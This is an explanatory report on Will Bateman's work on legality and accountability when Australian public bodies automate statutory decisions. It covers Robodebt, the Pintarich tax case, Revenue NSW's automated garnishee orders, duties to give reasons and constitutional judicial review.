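# Will Bateman on judicial review and accountability for AI used by public bodies

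## How do courts control government decisions, and what has Will Bateman written about automating them?

Will Bateman is an Australian public lawyer who studies the law that creates and limits the powers of government. He is a professor at the Australian National University (ANU), and most of his research concerns public money, such as central banking, government debt and budgets. Since 2019 he has also produced a small body of work on what happens to public law when agencies use software to make decisions. It starts from the idea of a statutory power, a power to decide or act that legislation gives to a named official or body. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, Bateman (2019) argued that the law controlling such powers presupposes a human decision-maker, and that lawyers should be sceptical of automating them until software can meet the same standards.

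Those standards grew up around decisions made by people, so it helps to follow one such decision through the system before adding any computers.

### Four ways to challenge a refused benefit

*Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector* (Bateman and Powles, 2021) describes an invented welfare rule under which an official must pay a benefit to anyone who is under 45, earned less than $10,000 in the last tax year and has no criminal convictions. Suppose a 25-year-old woman applies who earned $9,500 and has an upcoming court date for a driving offence. The official refuses her because the agency's records put her income at $10,500 and because the official treats the pending charge as a conviction. The first reason is a mistake of fact, and the second is a mistake of law.

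Her cheapest option is to ask the agency for an internal reconsideration, in which another officer can accept her payslips, read the rule correctly and make a new decision. Under Australian social security law, she generally has to do this before a tribunal will hear her case. But the second officer works for the same agency and follows the same guidance, so if the agency treats a pending charge as a conviction, the second officer probably will too.

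Merits review comes next, in which a tribunal reconsiders the decision and may replace it with the correct or preferable one. At the federal level this is done by the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. The tribunal can correct both mistakes, because it can hear new evidence, find that she earned $9,500 and decide that she qualifies. Its ruling decides her case but does not settle the law for everyone else, and a party who thinks the tribunal has misread the statute can appeal to the Federal Court on that question.

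Judicial review is narrower, because the court checks only whether a government decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. A judge will not normally reopen the evidence about her income, because an official who weighs that evidence and reaches the wrong figure has usually made a mistake within the power the statute gave. But an official who reads "conviction" to include a pending charge may have made a jurisdictional error, which is a legal mistake serious enough to put the decision outside that power and leave it without legal force.

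Even then she could lose, because an error usually counts as jurisdictional only if it could realistically have changed the result, and the finding that she earned too much would have defeated her application anyway. The High Court, Australia's highest court, refused relief for this kind of reason in *Hossain v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2018), where the tribunal's legal mistake did not affect a separate, sound ground for refusing a visa. The woman in the example would do better to have a tribunal correct the finding about her income first.

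People who seek judicial review of a federal decision have two main routes. Many use the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, or ADJR Act, which lists the grounds of challenge. It also entitles many applicants to a statement of reasons, in which the decision-maker sets out the facts found and the reasoning behind the decision. The other route is section 75(v) of the Australian Constitution, which lets the High Court issue orders against an "officer of the Commonwealth". Parliament can amend or repeal the ADJR Act, but it cannot remove section 75(v) by legislation. In *Plaintiff S157/2002 v Commonwealth* (2003), the High Court held that Parliament cannot stop the Court from correcting jurisdictional errors under that section. Applicants can often start instead in the Federal Court, which has a matching jurisdiction under the Judiciary Act 1903.

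A court that finds a jurisdictional error has three main orders at its disposal, which lawyers still know by their old names:

- Certiorari quashes a decision, which removes its legal effect.
- Prohibition forbids an official to do something unlawful, such as enforcing a debt that an invalid decision created.
- Mandamus compels an official to perform a legal duty, such as deciding an application that the agency has left undecided or has decided unlawfully.

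Section 75(v) names mandamus, prohibition and injunctions, and the High Court grants certiorari in support of them. If the applicant in the benefit case succeeded, the court would normally quash the refusal and order the agency to decide again according to law. It would not normally award her the money, and the agency could refuse her again if it had a lawful reason.

She can also complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent office that investigates how agencies behave. Complaining is free, and the Ombudsman can examine the design of a whole programme as well as her case, including conduct that is unfair but not illegal. But the Ombudsman can only make recommendations, so an agency that disagrees may leave the refusal in place.

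Robodebt tested how well these avenues cope with software. From 2015 the Australian government used this automated programme to demand repayments from welfare recipients, estimating their income in each period by averaging their annual earnings. Bateman and Powles traced what each avenue achieved. The tribunal found for individual recipients because an average did not prove what a person had earned. It had no power to order the agency to stop using the system, so the government complied in those cases and kept sending demands to everyone else. The Ombudsman published two critical reports, and the government adopted only some of the recommendations. The government conceded illegality in late 2019, more than four years after the programme began, in the Federal Court, which could give a binding ruling. A class action for compensation was still before that court when Bateman and Powles wrote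 in May 2021. They counted 373,000 people who had received the unlawful letters.

Tribunals and courts cannot act until somebody brings a case. The Ombudsman can investigate without a complaint but cannot order an agency to stop. An official who misreads a rule affects only their own caseload, and a complaint may catch the error in time, but a program with the same misreading applies it to every file it processes. The Attorney-General's Department later accepted much of this in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper on reform, which acknowledges that considerable harm can occur before merits review and judicial review stop unlawful action.

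### Written rules, learned patterns and the human in between

An automated decision system is software that makes a government decision or contributes to one. These systems differ in how the software reaches its output and in what an official then does with it, and both differences matter for the law.

Some systems follow rules that a person has written down. The invented benefit suits them because a programmer can turn age, income and convictions into three yes-or-no checks. Bateman and Powles compare this kind of software to an advanced calculator. It does not get tired or bored, and it will not misapply a simple rule. It fails when the code misstates the statute, when the rule does not reduce to simple conditions, or when circumstances have changed since someone wrote the code. For example, if a programmer draws the "convictions" field from a police database that also records charges,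 the program will refuse the woman every time because of her pending driving charge.

In machine learning, by contrast, engineers give the software a large set of past cases, and it extracts statistical patterns that it uses to make predictions about new ones. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a statute that requires payment for a "charitable purpose". No short list of conditions captures that phrase, but a model could compare a new application with earlier ones and infer whether it belongs with those that succeeded. However, past errors and prejudices can carry over, and even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. Bateman and Powles add that the data can be out of date. Their example is a hiring model that was trained on data about a thousand workers at a Michigan car factory in 1975 and now ranks applicants for a digital-marketing firm.

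Most automated federal systems in Australia were relatively simple and rules-based in late 2024, according to the Attorney-General's Department, like a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in the legislation. Robodebt was also rules-based. Its arithmetic was trivial, and the problem was its legal premise that an average could prove a debt, not the opacity associated with machine learning.

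The other difference is between systems that decide and systems that advise, though in practice this is a scale. At one end, a program pulls records from a database for an official to read. Further along, it recommends a result, and the official either works through the evidence independently or signs with little or no analysis. At the far end, the program issues the decision itself. Even when the software has done nearly all the work and the official signs without reading, the official is formally the decision-maker, just like one who checks everything.

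The position on that scale affects what a person can challenge. Courts have read the ADJR Act as applying to decisions that are "final or operative and determinative", a test from *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990). An intermediate conclusion generally does not count unless the statute provides for it separately and it resolves a substantive issue. So if a program scores the woman's application as suspicious and an official then refuses it, she can seek review of the refusal under the Act, but probably not of the score itself. She would have to show that relying on the score made the refusal unlawful, so she would need to know that the score existed.

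Bateman (2021), in *Model Law on the Registration of Algorithmic Decision-Systems*, avoids that gap by defining the law's scope to include both computerised systems for making decisions and those that "materially" affect decisions. His draft would cover a risk score that an official reads before refusing a benefit, if the score carried real weight. The draft does not specify how much weight is enough to be material.

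### Bateman's career and his writings on AI

Before he became an academic, Bateman was a solicitor at Herbert Smith Freehills, where he worked on appellate litigation, commercial disputes and banking. His Australian National University profile also records that he was an associate, a judge's legal assistant, to Justice Steven Rares of the Federal Court and Justice Stephen Gageler of the High Court, the two courts at the centre of federal judicial review. As an academic, he is known mainly for his work on public finance law. Cambridge awarded him its Yorke Prize in 2020 for work on public finance and constitutionalism, according to Singapore Management University's profile *Will Bateman*, which also lists advice to the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

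Bateman's work on AI came out of two overlapping projects at ANU. One was Humanising Machine Intelligence, which brought philosophers, social scientists, lawyers and computer scientists together to study the design of AI. Neilson (2020), in *Law scholar named chief investigator of AI project*, reported Bateman's appointment as a chief investigator in May 2020. The other project, funded by the Australian philanthropic organisation the Minderoo Foundation, dealt directly with AI in the public sector. ANU Law School's *Law and Technology* describes the project's aim as "concrete solutions (including model legislation)" for the use of AI by agencies and officials.

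His known writings on the subject make a short list:

- *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, which he dated October 2019 and the *Australian Law Journal* published in 2020, measures automated decisions against the doctrines that already bind officials.
- A response to the Australian Human Rights Commission, written with Julia Powles, a law scholar then at the University of Western Australia, belongs to the debate around the Commission's work on human rights and technology, which ended in a final report in 2021.
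- *Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector*, also with Powles and dated 7 May 2021, grades the law that governed four government systems in three countries.
- The model law of the same date drafts a compulsory public register of government algorithms, and Bateman (2021), in *Explanatory Memorandum*, sets out its purpose and the objections that he heard in consultation.
- "Coding legal norms", a chapter in the collection *Regulatory Insights on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), takes up the translation of law into code.

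This account of the 2020 article relies on its abstract and on works that cite it, because the full text is hard to get and ANU's repository restricts its copy until the end of 2099. In the repository's version of the abstract, Bateman wants lawyers to be "very sceptical" of automating statutory powers, but elsewhere the abstract has only "sceptical".

The *Legal Audit* is the widest-ranging work on the list. Bateman and Powles derive six criteria from the basic requirements of liberal democracy. Citizens should know how a technology reaches its results, and should have agreed to its use through specific legislation. Government should treat people as individuals and protect their basic rights. People should also be able to contest each use before an independent judge and obtain a remedy for any wrong. Each criterion is worth up to four points, for a maximum of 24. The Australian law that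 applied to robodebt scored 8. American law scored 4 for its handling of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. The program's owner keeps its workings secret. British law scored 5 for the transfer of patient records from the National Health Service to Google DeepMind, and 11 for live facial recognition by police.

The scores are the two scholars' own judgments, and the *Audit* has no scoring guide detailed enough for someone else to repeat the exercise. It also contains an arithmetic slip, giving robodebt one point for basic rights in the case study and two in the final table while leaving the total at 8. The scholars picked cases that had already ended in legal controversy, so readers can learn little from them about systems that run without trouble.

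All four cases scored zero for assent, because no legislature had specifically authorised the technology. Facial recognition, perhaps the most intrusive of the four, scored highest overall because the Court of Appeal of England and Wales could apply a statutory right to private life and an enforceable equality duty. Bateman and Powles note that there would be no obvious legal basis in Australia for stopping the police from using the same technology.

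No publication by Bateman on AI after 2022 was found for this report, though a dedicated search might find one. The Australian National University still lists the regulation of AI in the public sector among his research interests, and it records a project he leads that runs from 1 September 2026 to 30 June 2027. The entry gives no title, so the project could just as easily be about central banks as about AI.

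## Can an algorithm lawfully exercise a power that a statute gives to an official?

Bateman did not rule out the lawful automation of statutory powers, but in the 2020 article he argued that it carries a high legal risk, because the doctrines courts use to test official decisions developed around people. Those doctrines assume that the decision-maker can understand complicated legal texts and respond to changing conditions, and that someone can give clear reasons for the result. By default, they also place legal responsibility on a human being, who answers politically and socially for the decision as well.

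Bateman's argument is conditional in two places. He advises scepticism only "until" software meets these standards, so part of the argument may not apply to better software. The rule about responsibility holds only "by default", so Parliament can change it. A lawyer could therefore accept everything in the paper's abstract and still approve a particular system, provided that it interpreted the law well enough, its decisions came with proper reasons and a statute allowed it to decide.

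### Reading a statute as a court would

*Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) explains why interpreting a statute is more demanding in Australia than it may sound. Only courts can settle what a federal statute means, and they do not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous provision. An official who wants a decision to survive review should therefore read the statute as a judge would, considering the context and legal presumptions that can give a provision a meaning other than its ordinary one.

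Robert French, then Chief Justice of the High Court, added in a 2015 lecture that an official's reasoning must comply with the "logic of the statute". This requires the official to pursue the statute's purpose, consider the matters it makes mandatory, disregard those it forbids, make findings that the evidence can support, and follow a fair procedure.

Statutes also change often. Between 2013 and 2017 Parliament amended the Social Security Act about once a month, and the Income Tax Assessment Act 1997 every 3.4 weeks on average. An official can read the new version, but rules-based software keeps applying the old one until somebody rewrites the code.

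Huggins argues that code handles all this badly because a programming instruction has one fixed meaning and programmers prefer yes-or-no questions. For example, section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act 1953 lets the Commissioner of Taxation waive interest on a late tax debt if satisfied, among other grounds, that "special circumstances" make this "fair and reasonable". A programmer could write a list of qualifying events, such as a serious illness or a flood. Someone whose accountant had died while preparing the return would then not qualify, because that event wasn't on the list, even though nobody had judged the circumstances to be ordinary. The programmer would have made a choice that Parliament left to the Commissioner, and made it for every taxpayer at once.

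An Australian agency cannot ask a court to check such choices beforehand. In *Re Judiciary and Navigation Acts* (1921), the High Court held that it could not rule on what a statute means unless some immediate right, duty or liability depended on the answer. British courts have occasionally been willing to give guidance in advance. An Australian agency has to build its software on its own best reading of the statute, and gets an authoritative answer only after the system has started to affect people. Huggins's example is robodebt, where the statute tied entitlements to a person's earnings in each fortnight, not to an average.

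The difficulty remains even if an official stays in charge. Where a statute requires an official to consider something, courts expect an "active intellectual process", a test associated with *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). An official who adopts a program's output without thinking may not have considered the matter. Huggins cites Bateman's article on this point.

### A waiver that nobody had decided to give

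Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late, and in November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) sent him a statement for $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the ATO to waive all the interest under section 8AAG. The request went to Mr Celantano, an authorised officer in Hobart, who discussed it by telephone with Pintarich and the accountant in early December.

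Pintarich and Celantano understood their agreement differently. Celantano thought that Pintarich would pay the tax while the ATO kept considering the interest. Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the software produced a letter dated 8 December 2014, which he did not read before it was sent. In it the ATO agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. In May 2015 the ATO refused the waiver and demanded another $344,604.90. It later told him that it had issued the December letter in error, and in May 2016 it waived part of the interest.

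In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether the ATO had already used its power in December 2014. If it had, it could not use the power again less generously in 2016. All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that, on the letter's natural reading, the ATO had offered to settle the whole debt for the lump sum.

Pintarich still lost, by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision under section 8AAG needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had never reached a conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority took their test from *Semunigus v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs* (1999). In that case, nobody doubted that a tribunal member had reached a conclusion,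 and the dispute was about when it became final. The majority accepted that Pintarich might feel unfairly treated, but thought such mix-ups were unlikely to happen often.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought a general remark from *Semunigus* was a poor guide to such different facts. He would have asked whether Celantano was acting within the ATO's normal practices, and whether outsiders would take the letter for a decision. It did not matter to Kerr that the template had produced something Celantano never intended. He compared Celantano to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs and sends it without checking. He also found it artificial that the ATO stood by the letter's payment date while disowning its statement about interest. He doubted the problem would stay rare, because departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions.

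The majority had a fair point that section 8AAG requires the Commissioner to be satisfied of certain things before waiving interest, and nobody at the ATO had been. But that looks more like a reason to call the waiver invalid than a reason to deny that it happened, and the ATO had chosen not to argue that it was invalid. The difference matters because people can often rely on a flawed decision until a court sets it aside, whereas an agency can disregard something that was never a decision. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, which Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called a missed opportunity.

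In this case a person handled the file, a template supplied wording for his letter, and software decided nothing. But suppose a program had refused the benefit claimed by the 25-year-old woman in the earlier example, and no official had looked at her file. On the majority's test there would be no mental process and so, arguably, no decision. The ADJR Act provides for review of decisions, so the agency could respond to her application by saying it had not made one. Huggins warns that this creates a "perverse incentive", because an agency could avoid review by taking people out of the process altogether.

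The judgment is narrower than that fear suggests. The majority framed their ruling around section 8AAG and found the cases on reviewability under the ADJR Act of little help. If nobody has decided the woman's claim, she can still ask a court to order the agency to decide it, but she could not challenge the refusal for its errors. Someone with a favourable answer is worse off, since there may be no way to hold the agency to it. Pintarich tried to add arguments based on contract and on his reliance on the letter, but the Federal Court would not let him raise them for the first time on appeal.

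### Revenue NSW and the green lights

For people with unpaid fines in New South Wales, the missing mental process worked the other way, because it made the government's action unlawful.

Revenue NSW collects the state's taxes and fines. Under the Fines Act 1996 it can issue a garnishee order, which compels a bank to hand over money from the account of someone who has not paid a fine. It does not have to warn the person before issuing the order, though it will already have sent several notices about the debt. Revenue NSW issued 6,905 garnishee orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), a case study of the system behind the increase.

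The Act gives this power to the Commissioner of Fines Administration, who can authorise public servants to use it. Whoever uses it must first be "satisfied" that the Act permits enforcement against the person, and then "may" make an order. In some cases the Commissioner can decide to take no civil enforcement action. In others the Commissioner must take some action but can choose between a garnishee order, a seizure of property and a charge on land, and can direct a garnishee order to an employer instead of a bank.

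From early 2016 software made these choices. One program held the records of people with unpaid fines, and a rules engine called the Debt Profile Report picked the next step for each person. Its rules generally favoured actions that were lawful at that stage, likely to bring in the money promptly and cheap to administer. Every night the system sent the big four banks a file of orders covering thousands of people. If someone owed more than their account held, the bank generally emptied the account. The rules engine did not use machine learning, and no official had to approve an order before it went out.

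Complaints to the NSW Ombudsman about garnishee orders had already risen from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15, according to its report *Revenue NSW* (2024). Some people found out at the supermarket till that they could not pay for their groceries. In August 2016, Revenue NSW began leaving a minimum balance in each account. Two years later it added a machine-learning model, trained on the records of 60,000 people whom staff had judged eligible for refunds, to screen out people likely to be vulnerable. These changes made the system less harsh but did not address who was making the orders.

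Revenue NSW tried to deal with that in March 2019, after the Ombudsman raised doubts about legality. A staff member now received a summary of the day's whole list, often thousands of names, with a traffic light for each criterion. For example, one light showed whether everyone on the list was over 18 and under 70, and another showed whether anyone was known to be dead. If all the lights were green, the staff member approved the entire batch. But the software had already applied the same criteria when it compiled the list, so the lights were almost always green.

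The Ombudsman had suggested that Revenue NSW get legal advice, and when it did not, the Ombudsman consulted the barristers James Emmett SC and Myles Pulsford. In their opinion, the system was unlawful between early 2016 and March 2019 because no authorised person had gone through a mental process of reasoning to become satisfied, as the Act required, or had exercised the discretion. They doubted that the traffic lights had solved the problem. They thought one official might lawfully consider many people's cases at the same time, but could not lawfully approve the orders simply because a light was green. They advised that Parliament could change the Act or Revenue NSW could change the process.

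The opinion came out in November 2021 with the NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government*, a special report to the state parliament on automated decisions. Emmett and Pulsford also commented on a draft of the report, but its views are the Ombudsman's.

A formal investigation began in June 2023. In April 2024 the NSW Ombudsman found that Revenue NSW had acted contrary to law when it used the system to recover fines between January 2016 and March 2019. The Ombudsman made a milder finding about its conduct over the next three years, calling it "wrong" because the system did not give officials a clear and complete basis for their decisions or fully record them, but accepting that some of the decisions might have been lawful. The Ombudsman made broadly similar findings about other state debts, which Revenue NSW had collected through the same system for two years.

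By then the state's Solicitor General had advised that the version in use since May 2022 did comply with the Fines Act. The Solicitor General saw one remaining risk, rated as low, that an order might still be unlawful if the person had written in to explain their situation and the official never dealt with it. The Ombudsman recommended that Revenue NSW flag such letters for the official to read or send those cases to staff to handle manually, and the NSW Government announced that the agency would implement all the recommendations.

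These are the conclusions of an ombudsman and of government and independent counsel, and a court could disagree with them. They are still useful because they separate the complaint that software makes mistakes from the complaint that no official made the decision, which people usually raise together. The original system was unlawful because the Fines Act required an authorised person to be satisfied and nobody was. Nobody had to show that the software misread the Act or picked the wrong people, and many of those who complained did not dispute the debt. The version that the Solicitor General approved still used the same two programs to select people and prepare the orders.

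### Can existing law cope, or can Parliament fix it?

Some scholars doubt that automation requires much new law. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that American agencies could use machine learning comfortably within existing administrative and constitutional rules. Huggins reports their view and also cites Marion Oswald's argument that English rules on relevant considerations and on giving reasons could extend to algorithms. Huggins accepts that a well-designed system with suitable data need not conflict with administrative law, but thinks both doctrine and legislation will have to change.

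The Revenue NSW case gives the optimists some support, because ordinary doctrine was enough to identify the fault and lawyers could use it to judge the repairs. But that took years of pressure from an ombudsman, and most of the people who lost money did not know there was an automated system to complain about. Coglianese and Lehr were also writing about American law, so their argument is not much use to an Australian agency whose statute requires a particular official to be satisfied of something.

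Parliament has addressed the question more directly, through deeming provisions that many federal statutes now contain. These provisions let an official arrange for a computer to make certain decisions, and treat the computer's output as the official's own decision. Huggins cites a July 2017 news article that listed 29 provisions authorising computers to make decisions across 11 federal agencies. The areas covered include migration, social security, veterans' entitlements and child support.

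Under a provision like this, the program's refusal of the woman's benefit would count as a decision, and she could challenge it. Such a provision would also have given Revenue NSW much of the authority its first system lacked. This is consistent with Bateman's account, because a deeming provision displaces the default he described. According to Huggins, Bateman's article discusses what such provisions mean after *Pintarich*.

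*Accountable Automated Decision-making* points out that when a statute authorises automation, the decision-maker must still comply with the rest of administrative law. In Robodebt, for example, the averaging was unlawful even though, as Huggins notes, the Social Security (Administration) Act already allowed computers to make decisions.

It is also unclear how a deeming provision works when a statute requires an official to be satisfied of something. If a computer waived interest a taxpayer owed, the provision could treat the waiver as the Commissioner's decision, but it would not necessarily follow that the Commissioner had been satisfied that the circumstances were special. A careful drafter would address the official's state of mind as well as the decision.

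### What better software would change

Two years after Bateman's article, Huggins wrote that decades of research had still not produced a computational model of statutory interpretation as a whole. Much of that research depended on people turning legal language into formal rules before a computer could use it, whereas a language model can work from the words themselves. Given section 8AAG and a taxpayer's letter, it can assess whether an accountant's death is a special circumstance and write out a conclusion, without anyone having listed such a death in advance. So even if a discretion cannot be turned into a set of if-then rules, it no longer follows that software cannot handle it.

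The conclusion could still be wrong. The correct reading of a provision is the one a court would adopt, and where no court has considered it, there is no authoritative answer to check the model's reading against. A good lawyer faces the same uncertainty, but before relying on a model, an agency would want to know whether it interprets the section the same way when two applicants describe the same facts in different words, and whether it takes account of an amendment Parliament made last month. These are questions about performance, and better models can do better on both.

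Revenue NSW's first system would have been unlawful even if it had used a model that passed every such test and interpreted statutes better than the Commissioner does. The Fines Act lets the Commissioner authorise "any person employed in the Public Service" to carry out enforcement, and a program is not such a person. A better model would not have helped Pintarich either if it had only written a clearer letter, because Celantano would still not have made up his mind about the interest.

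It is harder to say whether a capable model could itself supply the mental process. The majority in *Pintarich* took their test from a case about a human tribunal member, and the dispute did not require them to ask whether anything other than a human mind would suffice. Kerr's approach mostly avoids this question because it depends on what the agency did and how that would appear to everyone else. On his view, an agency that set up a model to decide claims and sent out the results in an official's name could hardly deny that it had made decisions. Those decisions might still be unlawful if the statute had given the power to make them to somebody else.

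## Who must give reasons, who is responsible, and what can a court do when an automated decision is unlawful?

Suppose Parliament has authorised a program to decide benefit claims, and the program applies the statute correctly. Someone whose claim it refuses will still want to know why, and who is responsible for the refusal. These questions correspond to Bateman's other two assumptions, that somebody can give clear reasons for a decision and that a human is responsible for it.

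### Reasons an official may keep private

Australian officials often have no duty to give reasons for their decisions. Barry Osmond, a public servant in New South Wales, missed out on a promotion and appealed to the Public Service Board, which dismissed his appeal without giving reasons. The state's Court of Appeal ruled that the Board owed him reasons, but in *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986) the High Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the common law puts no general duty on administrators to give reasons, even for decisions that harm somebody's interests, and left it to legislatures to create one.

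In section 13 of the ADJR Act, the federal Parliament had already created a right to a statement of reasons for many decisions. The official normally has 28 days to provide the statement, which must also refer to the evidence behind the findings. The Act exempts some classes of decision. The right also applies only if there is a "decision", so an agency that succeeded with the *Pintarich* argument might escape section 13 too.

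*Osmond* does not refute Bateman's assumption, because the assumption concerns whether anyone can give reasons rather than whether anyone must. The Public Service Board presumably had reasons that it did not disclose, but an agency that relies on a model nobody understands may have no reasons to give, even when a statute requires them.

An engineer's explanation may not help either. If a model scores the 25-year-old woman's application at 0.83 for the risk of undeclared income, and an official refuses it, the engineer might report that three changes of address raised the score by 0.20 and irregular pay raised it by 0.15. The benefit depends on age, income and convictions, so she would not learn from even an accurate report of this kind which condition she had failed. She would learn from a legal statement of reasons that the official found she earned $10,500, relied on the agency's income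 records, and applied a limit of $10,000. She could then use her payslips to dispute the income finding.

The High Court described the standard in *Wingfoot Australia Partners v Kocak* (2013), a case about a Victorian medical panel. The panel's statement had to set out its actual path of reasoning in enough detail for a court to see whether the panel had made a legal error. The engineer's account might still be useful evidence, for example if it showed that the official had relied on something the statute made irrelevant.

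The Australian Human Rights Commission's final report of 2021 recommended that anyone entitled to reasons also be able to get a technical explanation that an expert could check. Edward Santow, then the Human Rights Commissioner, and Lyria Bennett Moses, a scholar of law and technology, had put a right to reasons at the centre of their article "Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". Huggins cites their article alongside Bateman's.

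The NSW Ombudsman was more flexible, suggesting that weaker explanations might be acceptable where people have stronger rights of review. That seems right for merits review, since a tribunal can decide the claim afresh without knowing how the software reached its answer. It works less well for judicial review, where the applicant has to find a legal error in the original decision and may have only the reasons to work from.

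### Can a language model write the reasons?

Generative AI can easily produce text that looks like a statement of reasons. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google service in disputes over unemployment benefits. The software would analyse hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend a result, and a human referee would sign the ruling or revise it. The department hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. It would also investigate every case where the referee disagreed with the software, which gives busy referees an incentive to agree.

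Pasquale objects that a language model only predicts the next word and has no lived experience of what a refusal does to a claimant. The first point is a weak basis for a legal rule, because a system that predicts words may still analyse a claim well. Pasquale also objects that the law may require the decision-maker to do the thinking personally, and that objection does not depend on how good the model is.

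In *Tickner v Chapman*, the Australian authority, a federal minister had to consider representations about a proposed development on land that some Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, but he relied on a summary. The Federal Court held that this was not enough. Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help a minister learn what the documents contained, but the minister could not simply adopt somebody else's assessment of their worth. On that reasoning, an official could use a model to find the relevant passages in a long file, but not to decide how much weight they deserve.

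Pasquale concedes that it is hard to prove afterwards that an official did not think about a decision, but timing can be good evidence. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court set aside two visa cancellations after finding that the minister had spent no more than 43 minutes on more than 700 pages. An Australian court might also set aside rulings by an official who approved one every five minutes. Pasquale does accept automation for simple, low-stakes matters, such as recreational fishing licences, provided that people can appeal to a human being.

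Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, is less strict about when reasons must be given. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, notes that English courts usually distrust reasons that an authority composes after its decision has been challenged, but he would accept later explanations more readily from automated systems because producing reasons on the spot could slow them down. This seems harmless for a rules-based program, since its log can record which rule it applied. But a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any result, and under *Wingfoot* a plausible justification is not enough. If an official refuses a claim on a hunch and asks a model to justify the refusal, the statement gives a false account of how the decision was made, even if its legal reasoning is sound.

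### Who answers for a machine?

The NSW Ombudsman cites Bateman's discussion of legal personality (pages 529–30) to support the point that the law recognises individuals and certain artificial persons, such as companies, as legal persons, but clearly not AI systems. Parliament can give a statutory power only to a legal person, and an official can delegate it only to another legal person.

A legal person doesn't need a mind, since a company has none. But a company acts through people and has assets that a court can reach. Parliament could presumably make a program a legal person by statute, though it is hard to see what an applicant would gain from an order against one. A program also couldn't bear the political and social responsibility Bateman means, because it can't lose its job or be questioned by a parliamentary committee.

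Under a principle from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), departmental staff can often exercise a minister's power on the minister's behalf. The NSW Ombudsman thinks the reasoning could extend to some uses of software, as long as the official keeps control and the software is a practical necessity, not just a more efficient option. Sales warns against assuming that the principle extends to automated systems at all.

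The Ombudsman also gives an example of how Parliament can move responsibility without abolishing it. A police officer who directs traffic has a legal power to tell drivers to stop. If Parliament replaces the officer with traffic lights, the new law would give someone at the roads authority the job of installing and maintaining the lights, rather than giving the lights the officer's power. That person can be held to account.

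### An order against an officer who did not decide

The Human Rights Commission's discussion paper proposed a rebuttable presumption that whoever deploys an AI decision system is legally liable for its use. In their response, Powles and Bateman wrote that "any liability rules which sought to circumvent" section 75(v) of the Constitution would be invalid. The NSW Ombudsman quotes this sentence.

This follows because section 75(v) is part of the Constitution, which an ordinary statute cannot override. If Parliament made a software supplier answerable for unlawful decisions instead of the agency, an affected person could still ask the High Court for orders against the responsible officer. A law that made the supplier pay compensation as well would not raise the same problem, because the section concerns orders to officials and does not mention damages.

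The protection is limited to what the High Court calls a "minimum provision of judicial review", and lawyers disagree about how much that minimum contains. McDonald (2010), in *The entrenched minimal provision of judicial review and the rule of law*, identifies two ways the rule of law might give it content. Bateman wrote about its scope in *The Constitution and the Substantive Principles of Judicial Review* (2011), long before he wrote about AI. Parliament also decides most of what officials may lawfully do. It can provide that a particular mistake does not make a decision invalid, which leaves the Court with its jurisdiction but much less to correct. A statute that excused a computer's errors in this way would be harder to challenge under section 75(v) than one that tried to remove the Court's jurisdiction.

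The section also refers to an "officer of the Commonwealth", and a fully automated decision may have no such officer behind it. Yee-Fui Ng and Maria O'Sullivan raised the possibility in 2019 that automation could therefore weaken the right to review. The NSW Ombudsman suggests that the section might instead make it unconstitutional for an agency to set up a system that leaves no officer against whom the Court can make orders.

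Neither may be necessary very often, because an applicant can usually identify an officer without identifying the person who made the decision. A court can direct mandamus to the official who has the duty to decide a claim, and prohibition to the official who would collect an invalid debt. Where a deeming provision treats an official as having made the decision, that official is the obvious respondent.

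An applicant can also sue the Commonwealth under section 75(iii). In *Plaintiff M61/2010E v Commonwealth* (2010), private contractors had assessed asylum seekers' claims for the government. The High Court did not need to decide whether a contractor was an officer of the Commonwealth, because the minister and the Commonwealth were also parties. It declared that one assessment had involved legal error and an unfair procedure. The case that exposed robodebt also ended with a declaration, which states the legal position without ordering anyone to do anything.

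### What it took to end robodebt

Robodebt compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits agency, with tax office records that covered longer periods, often a whole year. Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while he was on benefits for the other half. His $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year. The program would treat him as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight he was on benefits, and calculate that Centrelink had overpaid him.

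Staff may have used averages before 2015 to spot possible overpayments and ask about them. According to the NSW Ombudsman, the automated system instead treated the average as evidence of a debt, and recipients had to prove that they did not owe it. In some cases the system added a 10 per cent recovery fee.

Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019. Centrelink recalculated it to zero, so the court had no dispute left to decide. Centrelink dropped Deanna Amato's debt too, but her case continued. On 27 November 2019, with the government's consent, the court declared that the Commonwealth could not have been satisfied that she owed a debt on the basis of averaging. The Commonwealth therefore had no basis for adding a penalty or taking her tax refund. The government had stopped relying on averages alone earlier that month.

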